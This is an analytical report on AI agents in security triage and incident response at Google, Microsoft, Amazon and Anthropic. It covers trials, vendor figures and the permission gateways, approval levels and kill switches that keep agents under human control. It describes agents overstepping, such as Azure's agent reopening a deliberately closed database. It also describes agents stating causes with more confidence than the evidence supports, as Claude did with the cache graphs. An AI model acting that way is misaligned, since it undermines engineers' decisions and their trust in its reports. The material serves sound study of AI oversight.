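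Even the reassuring half of this result is weak. Each person saw only one planted false alarm, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points between the groups. The analysts also knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the others were correct, a warning that people at work may not get. They used the agent for only one session, but complacency would presumably grow over months of working with an agent that was nearly always right.

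Bono argues that because analysts mostly defer to the agent, it should be allowed to close emails it judges harmless by itself. This is reasonable on cost, but the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent wrongly cleared, compared with 83% in the control group. With automatic closing, they would have caught none. A company that wants to know what its agent misses should probably have people check a sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

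The same figures allow a rough comparison of the agent with and without human review, though the trial was not designed for this. On the 93 real emails, the agent alone would have had a perfect F1 score of 1.00. Analysts who checked its "malicious" verdicts lowered the score to 0.93 by rejecting some correct ones. With the agent at 80%, the score would be 0.80 for the agent alone and 0.77 with analysts, who removed some false alarms but also let real attacks through. This kind of review may therefore add little. But the errors were artificial, and the analysts were outsiders who did not know what normal mail at Microsoft looks like. To show that the agent could do this job alone, Microsoft would have to publish its results on a large random sample, including its real mistakes. Even that would only show that the agent can sort emails. Nobody in the trial had to find out who had clicked on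 a link or what the attacker did next.

### Chat assistants in 2024, and another vendor's agent

Microsoft's earlier trials tested Security Copilot as an assistant that answers questions and summarises records. In the first, Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave people four tasks, including summarising an incident and working out what a script does (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*). Bono and Xu (2024) report that the quality of investigations improved by 35% for novices but only 7% for professionals (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*).

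Bono and Xu ran the next trial with 181 freelancers, about half of whom had less than a year's experience of managing devices. The freelancers diagnosed failed sign-ins, explained the effects of device policies and worked out why a laptop did not comply with the rules. Accuracy rose by 34.53%, and time fell by 29.79%, again estimated with a model that holds accuracy equal. These results are now two years old and are weak evidence about current agents.

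Copilot's effect varied by task. When people wrote an answer from scratch, those with Copilot reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts and took 61% less time. On multiple-choice questions, they were 25% slower, though most of the slowdown came from the first question, when they were probably still learning to use the tool. In the control group, people who spent longer on the multiple-choice questions tended to score lower, so the assumption behind the equal-accuracy method does not always hold.

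Users also overestimated how much time Copilot had saved them. The measured saving was about 18 minutes, but 64.5% of users put it above 20 minutes and 41.9% above 30. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how many hours a tool saves them.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to stored files on AWS, and the other a series of failed logins. People with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Dropzone is a member of the association and supported the project, but the association says Dropzone had no influence on the content.

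The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the published figures differ. The Cloud Security Alliance announced improvements of 22% and 29%. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those are relative gains of 13% and 5%. Different scoring methods may account for the discrepancy, but neither source explains it. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, so those without the agent did not notice they were making more mistakes.

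### Google's test on real incidents

In all these trials, people worked on prepared cases for an hour or two. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, called field experiments the gold standard but listed reasons why Microsoft also runs laboratory experiments, such as privacy and the difficulty of measuring whether someone's work has improved.

Google ran an A/B test on real incidents of software that suggests their cause. When an engineer declares an incident, the software searches logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and shows her one probable cause with steps to check it. This is level L1 on Google's scale, since she still decides what to do and does it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the suggestions cut the average time to mitigate by 10% compared with incidents without them.

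The 10% average saving is the most relevant figure for on-call work, but Google published almost nothing about how it measured this. The white paper does not give the number of incidents, the length of the test, the average time without the tool or the margin of error. It also does not explain whether Google split incidents, engineers or whole teams between the two groups, or whether it did so at random. If teams could choose whether to use the tool, the keener ones may have been faster anyway. Nor does the paper report how often the tool's hypotheses were right. The average could combine many incidents in which a correct hypothesis saved half an hour with a few in which a wrong one wasted an hour.

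The 10% saving is compatible with the 43% for sign-in policies because finding the cause is only part of handling an incident. Suppose an incident takes 60 minutes to mitigate, and the engineer spends 20 of them looking for the cause. A tool that shortens the search by 30% saves six minutes, or 10% of the total. The rest of the time goes on noticing the problem, agreeing on a response, carrying it out and waiting for it to take effect, and a hypothesis about the cause helps little with those. Google reports a larger saving, about 44%, for its investigation dashboards, but only for the incidents they support, and it does not attribute that figure to an A/B test.

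### Security teams in live operations

Microsoft has also used data from live operations to study security teams, without controlling which teams adopted a generative AI tool. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adoption was associated with a 30.13% lower average time to resolve a security incident.

The organisations chose for themselves whether to buy the AI assistant, which weakens the evidence. An organisation that buys one may also be hiring analysts or replacing old software in the same months, and either change could make it faster. The result held up under several ways of modelling the data, but no model can correct for differences the data do not record. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

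Time to resolve is also a flawed measure because a team can lower it by closing incidents too early. A second study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence against this, as adopters were less likely to have to reopen an incident. They also had fewer alerts per incident and dealt faster with possible data leaks and conflicting device policies. This study has the same self-selection problem.

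A Microsoft sales sheet for Security Copilot cites the 2024 study but omits its caution. The sheet states that organisations using the product "report" a 30% reduction in time to resolution, "enabling faster threat containment". Microsoft's researchers estimated that figure; customers did not report it. It measures when teams closed incidents, not when they contained the attack.

Independent research in working security centres is still small in scale. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI companion for one centre and spent more than a year there while analysts used it as they liked. The more analysts adapted the companion to their own needs, the more they trusted it, and productivity improved. Trust may have come first, since analysts who already liked the tool had more reason to spend time adapting it.

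*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (November 2026) reports a randomized test in a working centre. Four analysts sorted sets of their organisation's past alerts without knowing that software had selected or ranked some of them. Two analysts who got a well-ranked set made no false escalations and agreed with each other fairly often, possibly because that set contained the most obvious attacks. On an unranked set of 2,000 alerts, one analyst escalated 62.2%, another 24.2% and a third 17.2%, and they agreed hardly more often than chance. When analysts differ this much on the same alerts, a trial needs many analysts to detect a tool's effect. The researchers calculated that theirs had about an 18% chance of detecting a real effect.

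## Incident response in production at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon use AI agents on live incidents in their own services, and all three have described how the agents work and published some results. The results cover far more incidents than any benchmark or trial, but they are totals and averages without the underlying records, and each company counts something different.

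### Google's AI Operator

At Google, a program called AI Alert intercepts alerts before the on-call engineer sees them. It has read-only access and spends about two minutes searching monitoring data, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, then attaches what it finds to the alert, with links to the sources.

AI Operator can also mitigate incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it as the first responder to alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and settles on a root cause and a mitigation. An engineer has to approve the mitigation for critical operations (L2 on Google's scale of autonomy), but in minor incidents AI Operator applies it on its own (L3). It then waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise it investigates again and plans a new mitigation.

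This last step stretches Google's definition of L3, under which people handle anything new that takes several steps. Google classes a system as L4 if it tries an alternative when its first action fails. AI Operator already does the planning part, but it is unclear whether it may also carry out a second mitigation without approval.

Engineers can follow the agent's reasoning while it works and redirect it at any step. If it can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its whole investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start again. Google wants agents to take over routine incidents, such as a local shortage of capacity or a task that fails for a known, temporary reason. The minor incidents that AI Operator handles alone are probably of this kind, though the white paper doesn't list them.

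AI Operator has run on "thousands of incidents" at Google. This figure counts runs regardless of outcome, and calculating the share of incidents it covers would require Google's total number of incidents. The white paper shows one run in which the agent found the cause and fixed the problem, and another in which it got the cause wrong and failed. A language model that grades the agent's work then critiqued the failed run and filed a bug report with a plan for improvement.

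The white paper gives no scores, though Google almost certainly knows how often the agent succeeds. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests a structured record of what the engineer did, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents, using these records as the answer key. A mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the record exactly, so an agent that suggests a rollback without naming the right program and version gets no credit. The test may be too strict, since it would also fail an agent that found a different mitigation that worked.

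### The gateway between the agent and the live system

AI Operator cannot run commands directly on the live system. It has to send each request to Actus, a separate program that decides whether and how to carry it out.

Suppose AI Operator requests to drain a cell, which means sending the traffic of one group of machines elsewhere. Actus keeps the list of actions that agents may request, including draining. It fills in the details of the request to make a specific plan, then does a dry run to predict the plan's effects without changing anything. Actus also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions already under way.

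Actus then assesses the risk, taking into account the time of day, deployments in progress, other open incidents and how much more unreliability the service is allowed. Draining a cell, for example, is usually safe, but at a region's busiest hour the other machines may have no room for the extra traffic. If the risk is too high, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Otherwise, Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking whether it worked.

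In large, complicated outages, Google's engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permissions from all agents at once. Google also gives agents their own identities so they don't inherit their developers' broad permissions. It limits how many actions agents can take in a given time.

The main advantage of this design is that the safety checks don't depend on the language model. Google also calls Actus an agent, but its checks are fixed rules that stay the same when the company replaces the model behind AI Operator. The checks limit the damage from a wrong decision but do little to prevent one, because they can't establish that a diagnosis is right. If AI Operator attributes errors to the wrong release and requests a rollback, the rollback may pass every check because it is harmless. Users would then keep seeing errors until AI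 Operator tried something else or called an engineer.

### Google's investigation dashboards

Google's largest published time saving comes from a different tool, its investigation dashboards, which gather the evidence for one incident on a single page. An engineer would otherwise collect that evidence from many fixed dashboards. Product teams have written more than a hundred "troubleshooters" for the tool, each of which automatically checks for particular symptoms. The dashboards search for anomalies, compare their timing with the alert, select those worth investigating and, at best, identify the root cause. An engineer can then start a remedy from the same page.

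Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut time to mitigate by roughly 44% for supported incidents. Teams presumably write troubleshooters for the kinds of failure they know well, so supported incidents may be easier than average. The saving across all incidents must be smaller, but Google has not given the proportion that the dashboards support. If it were a quarter, and those incidents would otherwise take as long to mitigate as the rest, the overall saving would be 11%, close to the 10% that Google measured in its A/B test of suggested causes.

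Machine learning also increased the number of findings on the dashboards by 195%. The extra findings are useful only if most of them are relevant, because an engineer has to read them during an outage.

Some outages trigger no alert because nobody foresaw that kind of failure. To catch these, Google built Detectr, which reads social media posts, support requests and forum messages, discards irrelevant ones, groups the rest and reports likely outages to the responsible team. Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search teams use it, and it was the main way engineers learned of many outages. Google estimates that earlier detection has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total.

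### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft uses Azure SRE Agent internally and sells it to customers. The agent starts work when an alert fires, when a ticket arrives from an incident system such as PagerDuty, or at scheduled times. It reads logs, metrics, source code and recent deployments. For complex incidents, it proposes possible causes and tests them against the data. A team can also upload its troubleshooting guide, which the agent turns into a plan. According to the Microsoft blog post *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), the agent's built-in actions include running Azure and Kubernetes commands and changing cloud resources.

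Each team decides what the agent may do alone. According to Microsoft, the options range from recommendations to automatic responses within set limits. The same agent could therefore be at L1 in one team and L3 in another.

In a demonstration in February 2026, Microsoft had the agent handle two staged incidents, with a person only clicking to approve. In one, the agent found and killed runaway processes that were overloading a virtual machine's processor. In the other, a web application could not reach its database because someone had switched off public access to the database server. The agent switched it back on and added a firewall rule.

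The second fix restored the service, but it also gives a good reason to require an engineer's approval. Companies often close a database to the public internet on purpose. An engineer who knew that the security team had done so that morning would reject the agent's proposal and connect the application in another way. The agent can take that decision into account only if it appears in the records the agent reads.

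Microsoft often limits agents in its recent customer products more than its internal figures would suggest. Its *azure sre agent* page includes several posts from its Ignite conference in November 2026. One introduces a debugging session for Azure Container Apps, a service that runs customers' programs, in which the agent asks for permission before it reads anything and never changes a resource. Another announces connections to AWS and Google Cloud, with the Google Cloud connection initially read-only. In a separate guide for companies with Windows web servers, the agent recommends fixes and people carry them out. Its author, a Microsoft employee, writes that customers typically start this way.

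### Four sets of figures for one agent

Microsoft has published figures on its internal use of the agent at least four times.

| Date | Incidents | Hours saved | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | No figure | Over 20,000 so far | "Microsoft product teams" |
| 10 March 2026 | Over 35,000 "mitigated" | Over 20,000 "every month" | Over 1,300 agents |
| 5 April 2026 | Over 35,000 "handled autonomously" in nine months | Over 50,000 in nine months | No figure |
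| 25 August 2026 | Over 1.5 million "processed", "up to 50%" resolved without a person | No figure | Over 3,000 services |

The apparent 43-fold rise in incidents from March to August may overstate the growth, because the August figure includes every incident the agent looked at, while the 35,000 for March may include only those it resolved alone. In that case, the comparable figure for August would be at most 750,000, or about 21 times as many. It could be far lower, because "up to 50%" may describe only the best team or month. The number of agents also can't be compared with the number of services, since one agent may look after several services.

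The figures for hours are even harder to reconcile. In November, the reported total saved to date was 20,000 hours. In March, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) gave the same number as a monthly saving. At that rate the agent would save 50,000 hours in two and a half months, but a few weeks later AbdulAziz reported 50,000 hours over nine months. Another copy of the March announcement omits "every month". It is probably a later version, because it carries a notice about prices from 15 April. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft removed "every month" because it was a mistake.

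If so, 20,000 hours was probably an old total that Microsoft reused in March. Treating the November and April figures as running totals gives about 30,000 extra hours in four and a half months, or about 6,600 a month. This estimate is rough because the two totals may not start from the same date. Microsoft also did not explain how it measured the hours. The April figures work out to about 1.4 hours per incident, which is plausible. But that figure may rest on engineers' estimates, and users in Microsoft's Copilot trial overestimated how much time they had saved.

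AbdulAziz also reports that the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts web applications, cut its time to mitigate to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when people worked without the agent. That would make the agent about 800 times faster, but the two figures probably don't describe the same kind of incident. A team that took 40 hours to stop the harm in a typical serious outage would soon lose its customers, so the average probably includes minor problems that waited days for attention. A few of those are enough to distort it. If nine incidents take half an hour each and a tenth takes 400 hours, the average is about 40 hours. The median would be a fairer comparison, ideally for the types of incident that the agent now handles.

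Some of the "incidents" may not be outages. AbdulAziz quotes an engineer who praises the agent for helping with quota requests, in which customers ask for a higher limit on a resource. Staff used to process these manually, so automating them saves work, but it takes much less judgement than finding a fault. An agent can also resolve an incident without changing anything, if the alert was false or the fault cleared by itself. Microsoft's August announcement doesn't separate these cases from repairs.

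Microsoft's use of the agent has almost certainly grown a lot, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. The Ignite posts on cloud connections and debugging sessions include no newer totals.

### Amazon's agent and what it may change

AWS launched a preview of AWS DevOps Agent in late 2025. According to AWS, the agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives. It first judges how serious the incident is and links duplicate tickets to the main one to avoid investigating the same fault repeatedly. Then it compares metrics, logs, code and recent deployments.

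In an example from AWS, an alarm fires because a web service is returning too many errors. In a four-minute investigation, the agent tests several explanations and finds that a database is refusing some writes after a recent code change. It identifies the change responsible, posts the diagnosis to the team's chat channel, and suggests either buying more database capacity or rolling back the change.

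For most of its first year, the agent only drafted plans, and engineers carried them out, which is L1 on Google's scale. On 25 August 2026, AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that create or change resources are off by default, according to AWS's *What's new* log. To use them, a customer has to switch them on and give the agent a role with the necessary permissions. AWS records every approval and action under the name of the person who approved it.

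An outside test, Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, supports this description. In it, the agent repaired a faulty network route for an engineer. The agent asked for approval before each change, and during each operation it held only the permissions for what the engineer had approved. When it tried to open a firewall port, AWS blocked the attempt because that operation was not on the list of supported actions. With directed actions switched on, the agent therefore works at L2.

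A team can also have a second agent carry out the plan. In a setup AWS describes, the operations agent passes its plan to a coding agent, which edits the infrastructure code and submits the change for review. After a developer approves the change, the normal release process deploys it. This is slower than running a command directly, but the change goes through the same review as any other and stays in the infrastructure code.

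In a workshop description reproduced in *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide* (Bhat, 2026), AWS acknowledges that most AI agents "stop at the root cause report", leaving people to apply the fix. Participants in the workshop, held at the company's conference this month, built a second agent to apply it. If a whole group of data centres appeared to be failing, that agent had to consult a third, which specialized in resilience, before it acted.

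### Amazon's accuracy figures

Accounts of Amazon's agent use the figure of 86% in two different senses, the first of which is accuracy. At the company's conference in December 2025, two AWS employees reported that the agent had found the root cause in 86% of more than 1,000 internal incidents, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an outside project's write-up of the talk. When AWS put the agent on general sale in March 2026, it instead cited the 94% reported by users of the preview.

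The 86% and 94% figures describe different incidents and were probably judged by different people, so the rise over four months may not reflect progress. AWS's own engineers work on some of the most complicated systems in the world, whereas a preview customer may have tried the agent on a handful of familiar faults. AWS also wrote that users reported "up to" 75% lower time to resolve, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy. If "up to" applies to all three, 94% is the best customer's result and not the average. Others repeated the figure without that qualification, including a software developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) who called the preview's numbers "compelling".

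AWS reports that in nine teams at Amazon Ads, Amazon's advertising business, an average of 86% of tickets received an automated root cause analysis in April and May 2026. This figure measures coverage and does not show how many of the analyses were right. Over the same period, investigation time fell by 58% and average time to resolve fell by 33%.

Those last two figures are consistent if investigation used to take about 57% of the time to resolve an incident and everything else took as long as before. They are more informative than the accuracy figures, because a wrong diagnosis would usually make an incident take longer. Amazon notes that the number of incidents stayed stable, so the teams didn't become faster just because they had less to do. But a comparison of nine teams before and after they adopted the agent can't rule out other causes. The incidents might have been easier in those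 two months, or the teams might have improved their runbooks, the written procedures for known problems, while preparing them for the agent.

Audible, which Amazon owns, reports a median resolution time of 8.5 minutes and says the agent cut resolution time by more than 100 minutes per incident. It also reports that teams resolved incidents faster with the agent than without it in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, the agent made no difference or slowed the team down, which is roughly consistent with its 84% accuracy. Audible could not observe how long the same incidents would have taken without the agent, so it must have compared them with similar past incidents or with estimates.

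### A night alarm at Kiro

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written by a member of an Amazon team, describes that team's work with an agent in much more detail. The team runs the servers that pass requests from users of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It investigates alarms with Kiro's own command-line agent rather than AWS DevOps Agent.

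At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because answers from one model were stalling halfway through. A program that watches the ticket queue started an agent on the new ticket. The agent looked through an index of 107 playbooks, read the one that matched, and queried logs and metrics. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a diagnosis with links to the supporting queries. It had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, a bug in production or a capacity scaling problem, and it recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the report and replied with a one-sentence instruction.

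The agent did nearly all the investigating in this case but didn't settle on one cause, and the engineer made the decision. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. That percentage measures how much of an investigation is looking things up, not how much of the work is automated, and the few calls that write something can still matter more than all the others.

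To show where the agent is most valuable, Somarouthu describes an investigation that a person would probably not have attempted at night. An alarm seemed to show that a new model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the server group that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two groups. Following this up exposed a hidden bug in another team's software.

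The team stores each correction an engineer makes and gives it to the agent in later sessions. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed investigations. These counts do not give an error rate, because one correction can prevent the same mistake many times and engineers may have missed other mistakes. The method has failed at least once, when the software that records lessons accepted whatever text was waiting to be saved.

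### The three companies on the same five measures

The table sets out the latest figures on the five measures of automation.

| Measure | Google (AI Operator) | Microsoft (Azure SRE Agent) | Amazon (AWS DevOps Agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at | "Thousands" | Over 1.5 million | 86% of tickets in nine Ads teams |
| Diagnosed correctly | No figure | No figure; 89% of responses positive in one service | 86% of over 1,000 internal incidents; 84% at Audible |
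| Proposed an action | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Acted after approval | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Closed alone | No figure, but allowed for minor incidents | "Up to 50%" | No figure; every change needs approval |

Microsoft's total is hundreds of times larger than Google's, but the two count different things, so the gap doesn't show that Microsoft is ahead. Google counts runs of an agent that can act on the live system and leaves out AI Alert, which is read-only. Microsoft counts everything its agent processed, at any level of permission. Google and Microsoft both let their agents change live systems without approval in some cases. Amazon's product does not, though the Ads teams have begun experimenting with additional agents that would write and release fixes on their own.

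Microsoft is also the only one of the three companies with a company-wide figure for incidents that AI agents resolve without human help. Malik's 96.6% figure covers only qualified incidents in Azure's network.

None of the companies gives figures for the two middle measures, although these would be the most useful for deciding when an agent no longer needs approval. Approval adds little except delay if engineers accept 99 of 100 proposals unchanged and the mitigations work, but it would be reckless to let the agent act alone if they reject one in five. Google and Microsoft could publish much better figures, because Google records every step AI Operator takes and Microsoft's product has a dashboard that sorts incidents into those the agent reviewed, those it assisted with, those it mitigated and those waiting for a person.

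### How far to trust the sellers

Microsoft and Amazon sell the agents whose results they report, and Google sells cloud services and AI models, so all three have a reason to publish their best numbers. This probably affects which numbers they publish more than whether those numbers are true. Microsoft could choose its example of a 3-minute mitigation from thousands of services, and AWS decides which customers appear on its website.

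The choice of baseline can also make an agent look more effective than it is. AWS reports that Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, cut the time to resolve one disruption by 77%, from two hours to 28 minutes. Only the 28 minutes was measured; the two hours is an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. A single incident is also weak evidence of how much time would be saved in others.

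Google's evidence is the strongest on method. It describes its nightly tests and used an A/B test for one tool, but it withholds most of the results. Amazon gives the number of teams, the region and the months for its Ads figures, which is enough to see how limited they are. Microsoft explains its figures the least. None of the three has published data that an outsider could use to check a success rate.

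The companies' statements about what their agents may not do are more credible, because a seller gains little by overstating how much supervision its product needs, although a reputation for safety also helps sales. Classmethod's test confirmed AWS's account of its approval rules. Outside testers have also found errors that the headline figures don't show. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* found the agent excellent at gathering evidence, but warned that it could confidently name the wrong cause and that nobody should apply its fixes blindly.

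Customers can run a similar test. AWS suggests giving the agent an incident from the past 30 days and comparing its findings with the team's own. Microsoft also recommends starting with a familiar incident, because the team already knows what a good answer looks like. The test is weaker if the agent can read the team's code and tickets, which may already contain the fix and an explanation of the fault. A more reliable test would hide everything written after the alarm from the agent, or have it investigate new incidents for a few weeks while engineers work without seeing its answers.

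## Operations inside AI developers

AI developers run large clusters to train models and answer users' requests. Conditions there should favor agents. Many OpenAI employees have early, unlimited access to new models, according to the technology publication Every. Anthropic's engineers also have unlimited use of its models and sit near the researchers who train them, as the reliability engineer Alex Palcuie points out in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. If these companies still need people to run operations, others probably do too.

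### Anthropic's first responder for failed tests

Continuous integration (CI) automatically tests code changes before engineers merge them into the shared codebase. When it breaks, engineers can't merge their work, or faulty code gets through untested. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, written mainly by the CI engineer Sachin Malhotra and online by early September 2026, describes an agent that has been his team's first responder to CI failures for several months.

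The agent runs on Claude Tag, a form of Claude that works inside a company's Slack channels and retains memory of what happened there. It has its own service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) and access to the monitoring tools a CI engineer needs. Its instructions are text files that the team revises as it does code.

Fixed rules raise the alerts. The agent reads each one and uses written criteria to decide whether to call the engineer or leave it until morning. For example, the criteria might tell it to call if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes and no deployment is under way. This gives the agent a real decision, because if it wrongly leaves an alert until morning, no one looks at it that night. Malhotra doesn't report how often that has happened.

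When an incident occurs, a coordinating agent starts several others, and each checks one source, such as the logs, recent code changes or the state of the Kubernetes cluster. The coordinator then combines their findings into a situation report. The agents follow written guides to particular kinds of bug. Malhotra produced one 617-line guide by working through an incident with Claude step by step and then having Claude write down the procedure. The agents also start each investigation by reading a log of past incidents, which Claude keeps up to date. One entry records a mistake by Malhotra, who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the measurements.

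Claude's first analysis comes a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, about as long as the agent at Amazon's Kiro spent on its night alarm. In the fastest cases, Claude identifies the root cause in its first report within four minutes. It wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. Anthropic gives no accuracy rate, and Malhotra writes that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time.

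### Forty-four missing tests

At ten one evening, when Malhotra was on call, a colleague wrote to him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. In the past, he would have spent an hour at his laptop. This time he asked Claude what it could see. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when a feature flag was switched on, and that it would be safe to switch the flag off. Malhotra asked his colleague to do that. Three minutes later, Claude reported that the rules for skipping those tests were gone and that the error rate was back to normal.

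After an incident, Claude's standing instructions require it to write up the cause and the fix in its log and add them to the handover report, which the next engineer on call gets on Monday. Another agent, ci-weather, combines information from all current incidents into a status report that anyone at Anthropic can read, so engineers can decide whether to hold back their changes without asking the CI team. The team had to revise its format several times before people found it readable.

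In this incident, the agent did all of the investigation and checked the repair, while people noticed the fault, chose the response and carried it out. This division of work is L1 on Google's scale. The agent saved Malhotra most of an hour, but he was still interrupted. The tests had been missing since the morning, and the 14-minute median would exclude those hours because it is measured from when an incident opens. No alert reached the team earlier, possibly because tests that don't run can't fail.

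Claude usually proposes a fix as a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Sometimes it tells the team that part of the cluster needs to come out of service, or explains exactly how to add capacity during a surge in demand. In all these cases, a person makes the change. Anthropic's setup kit for customers similarly restricts the agent it creates to read-only access.

Malhotra has built a second agent that does change live systems. Most of his team's new code goes out behind feature flags, and this agent manages the rollout. It sends a little traffic to the new code, watches for problems, and automatically increases or decreases that traffic. If nobody approves the individual steps, as "automatically" suggests, the agent works at L3 on this narrow task.

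This second Anthropic agent, which changes live traffic, runs with Malhotra's own permissions, an arrangement that Google avoids. The first agent, which mostly investigates, has its own identity.

### Two faults that Claude found quickly

Palcuie's team has the harder job of keeping Claude itself available to users. In his talk, which QCon London (2026) lists for 17 March, he said Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents. But since January he had been turning to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards.

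Palcuie explains the apparent contradiction with the OODA loop, a model of decision-making from the US Air Force. Its steps are to observe what is happening, orient by working out what it means, decide what to do, and act. He considers language models superhuman at observing, because they can query every data source at once, rarely make mistakes in the query language and don't tire after thousands of lines of logs. Both of his success stories are mainly about observing.

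On New Year's Eve, requests to one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, began to fail with internal errors. Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate. He had already written it a guide to the path a request takes through Anthropic's servers, and it also had a company-wide file describing where to find data. Within seconds, Claude Code traced the errors to the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without this failure, so Claude Code read some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. It then looked up the senders and found about 200 accounts that had all started sending these requests at roughly the same time that evening.

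Claude kept going and found that these accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000, created at nine a minute with the same email pattern. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug for another team and not thought to call the people who deal with account abuse.

In the second case, programs on the servers were crashing. While Palcuie read through the logs by hand, a colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training had Claude Code analyze them. Before Palcuie had finished two pages, Claude Code had found the file, the line and the error message. It also found that the crashes occurred on two independent kinds of hardware, which made a fault in one supplier's machines unlikely. It then checked whether a new release had gone out just before the crashes began.

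Palcuie says Claude found the root cause here, but also says it was only gathering signals and not yet reasoning about the cause. The second description is more accurate, because Claude found where the program failed, but an engineer would still have to find out why the program received the duplicate identifier that made it crash.

### The lost cache

Claude failed at the next step, orienting. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new token it needs certain intermediate results for all the earlier ones. Those results never change, so the servers store them in the KV cache, short for "key" and "value". Without it, a model that writes 1,000 tokens would have to process 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 tokens, or about 500,000, instead of 1,000, not counting the user's prompt.

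The cache can take up gigabytes, and it breaks easily. When it breaks, the servers have to process many prompts again from the beginning. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. But the extra load came from the lost cache. More servers might have absorbed some of that load, but they wouldn't have fixed the cache.

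Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says a note in its instructions can prevent this particular mistake, but Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in the other 99 situations. He also worries that new colleagues would immediately believe the wrong explanation. An experienced engineer would consider the cache, having seen the same outage many times.

When Claude investigated the fraud on New Year's Eve, it followed up each finding with another query, but with the cache it stopped at the first explanation that fitted the graph. A count of new prompts from users might have ruled that explanation out. The agents in Cloud-OpsBench also often stopped at the first explanation that fitted.

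Palcuie had similar trouble when he asked Claude what had changed just before an incident. His company keeps a selective record of major changes, which Claude searches quickly, even reading the code involved. But Claude then tends to report three possible causes as if it had found the root cause. He advises rolling back a suspect release anyway, if that is easy, to see whether the errors stop.

Anthropic's reliability engineers also use Claude to draft incident reviews from chat logs and meeting transcripts. Palcuie rates the drafts as about 80% of the way to a finished review. They are weakest on causes, because Claude settles on a single one and doesn't know the company's history, such as why nobody tested a backup database. The team therefore has Claude mark whatever it is unsure of, and nobody treats the review as official until a person has resolved every mark. Claude also writes summaries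 for the next shift, which Palcuie calls probably the least complicated gain.

Two of Palcuie's concerns would remain even if Claude's diagnoses improved. The first is that engineers learn to handle large outages by handling small ones, so someone who only approves Claude's rollbacks may not be ready when Claude fails. The second, specific to AI developers, is that an outage can take down Claude itself. In his speaker biography, Palcuie jokes that he then has to fix Claude without Claude. A company that relies on an agent during outages needs people, or a second model hosted elsewhere, to handle those that also take down the agent.

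### Whether Anthropic's two accounts conflict

In both Malhotra's and Palcuie's teams, Claude collects the evidence and people decide what to do about it. Their accounts differ mostly because they mean different things. Malhotra calls Claude his team's first responder, meaning that it writes the first report. Palcuie says in his talk that language models can't be trusted for incident response, but he was asking whether Claude could replace the people on call, and Malhotra's team hasn't replaced them either.

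Fixing CI failures also differs from fixing faults in Claude's serving system. Many CI failures presumably follow a recent change that someone can reverse, as with the 44 tests, and the people affected are colleagues. The serving system runs on several kinds of chip across several clouds, and a fault there can generate extra load that looks like the cause of the fault. The agents tested in SREGym also struggled with failures that keep themselves going.

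Malhotra's article also appeared up to six months after Palcuie spoke in March, partly about events in December. Anthropic's models improved considerably in between, so Claude might no longer misread the cache graphs. But neither team has published a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two accounts comes from better models and how much from easier incidents.

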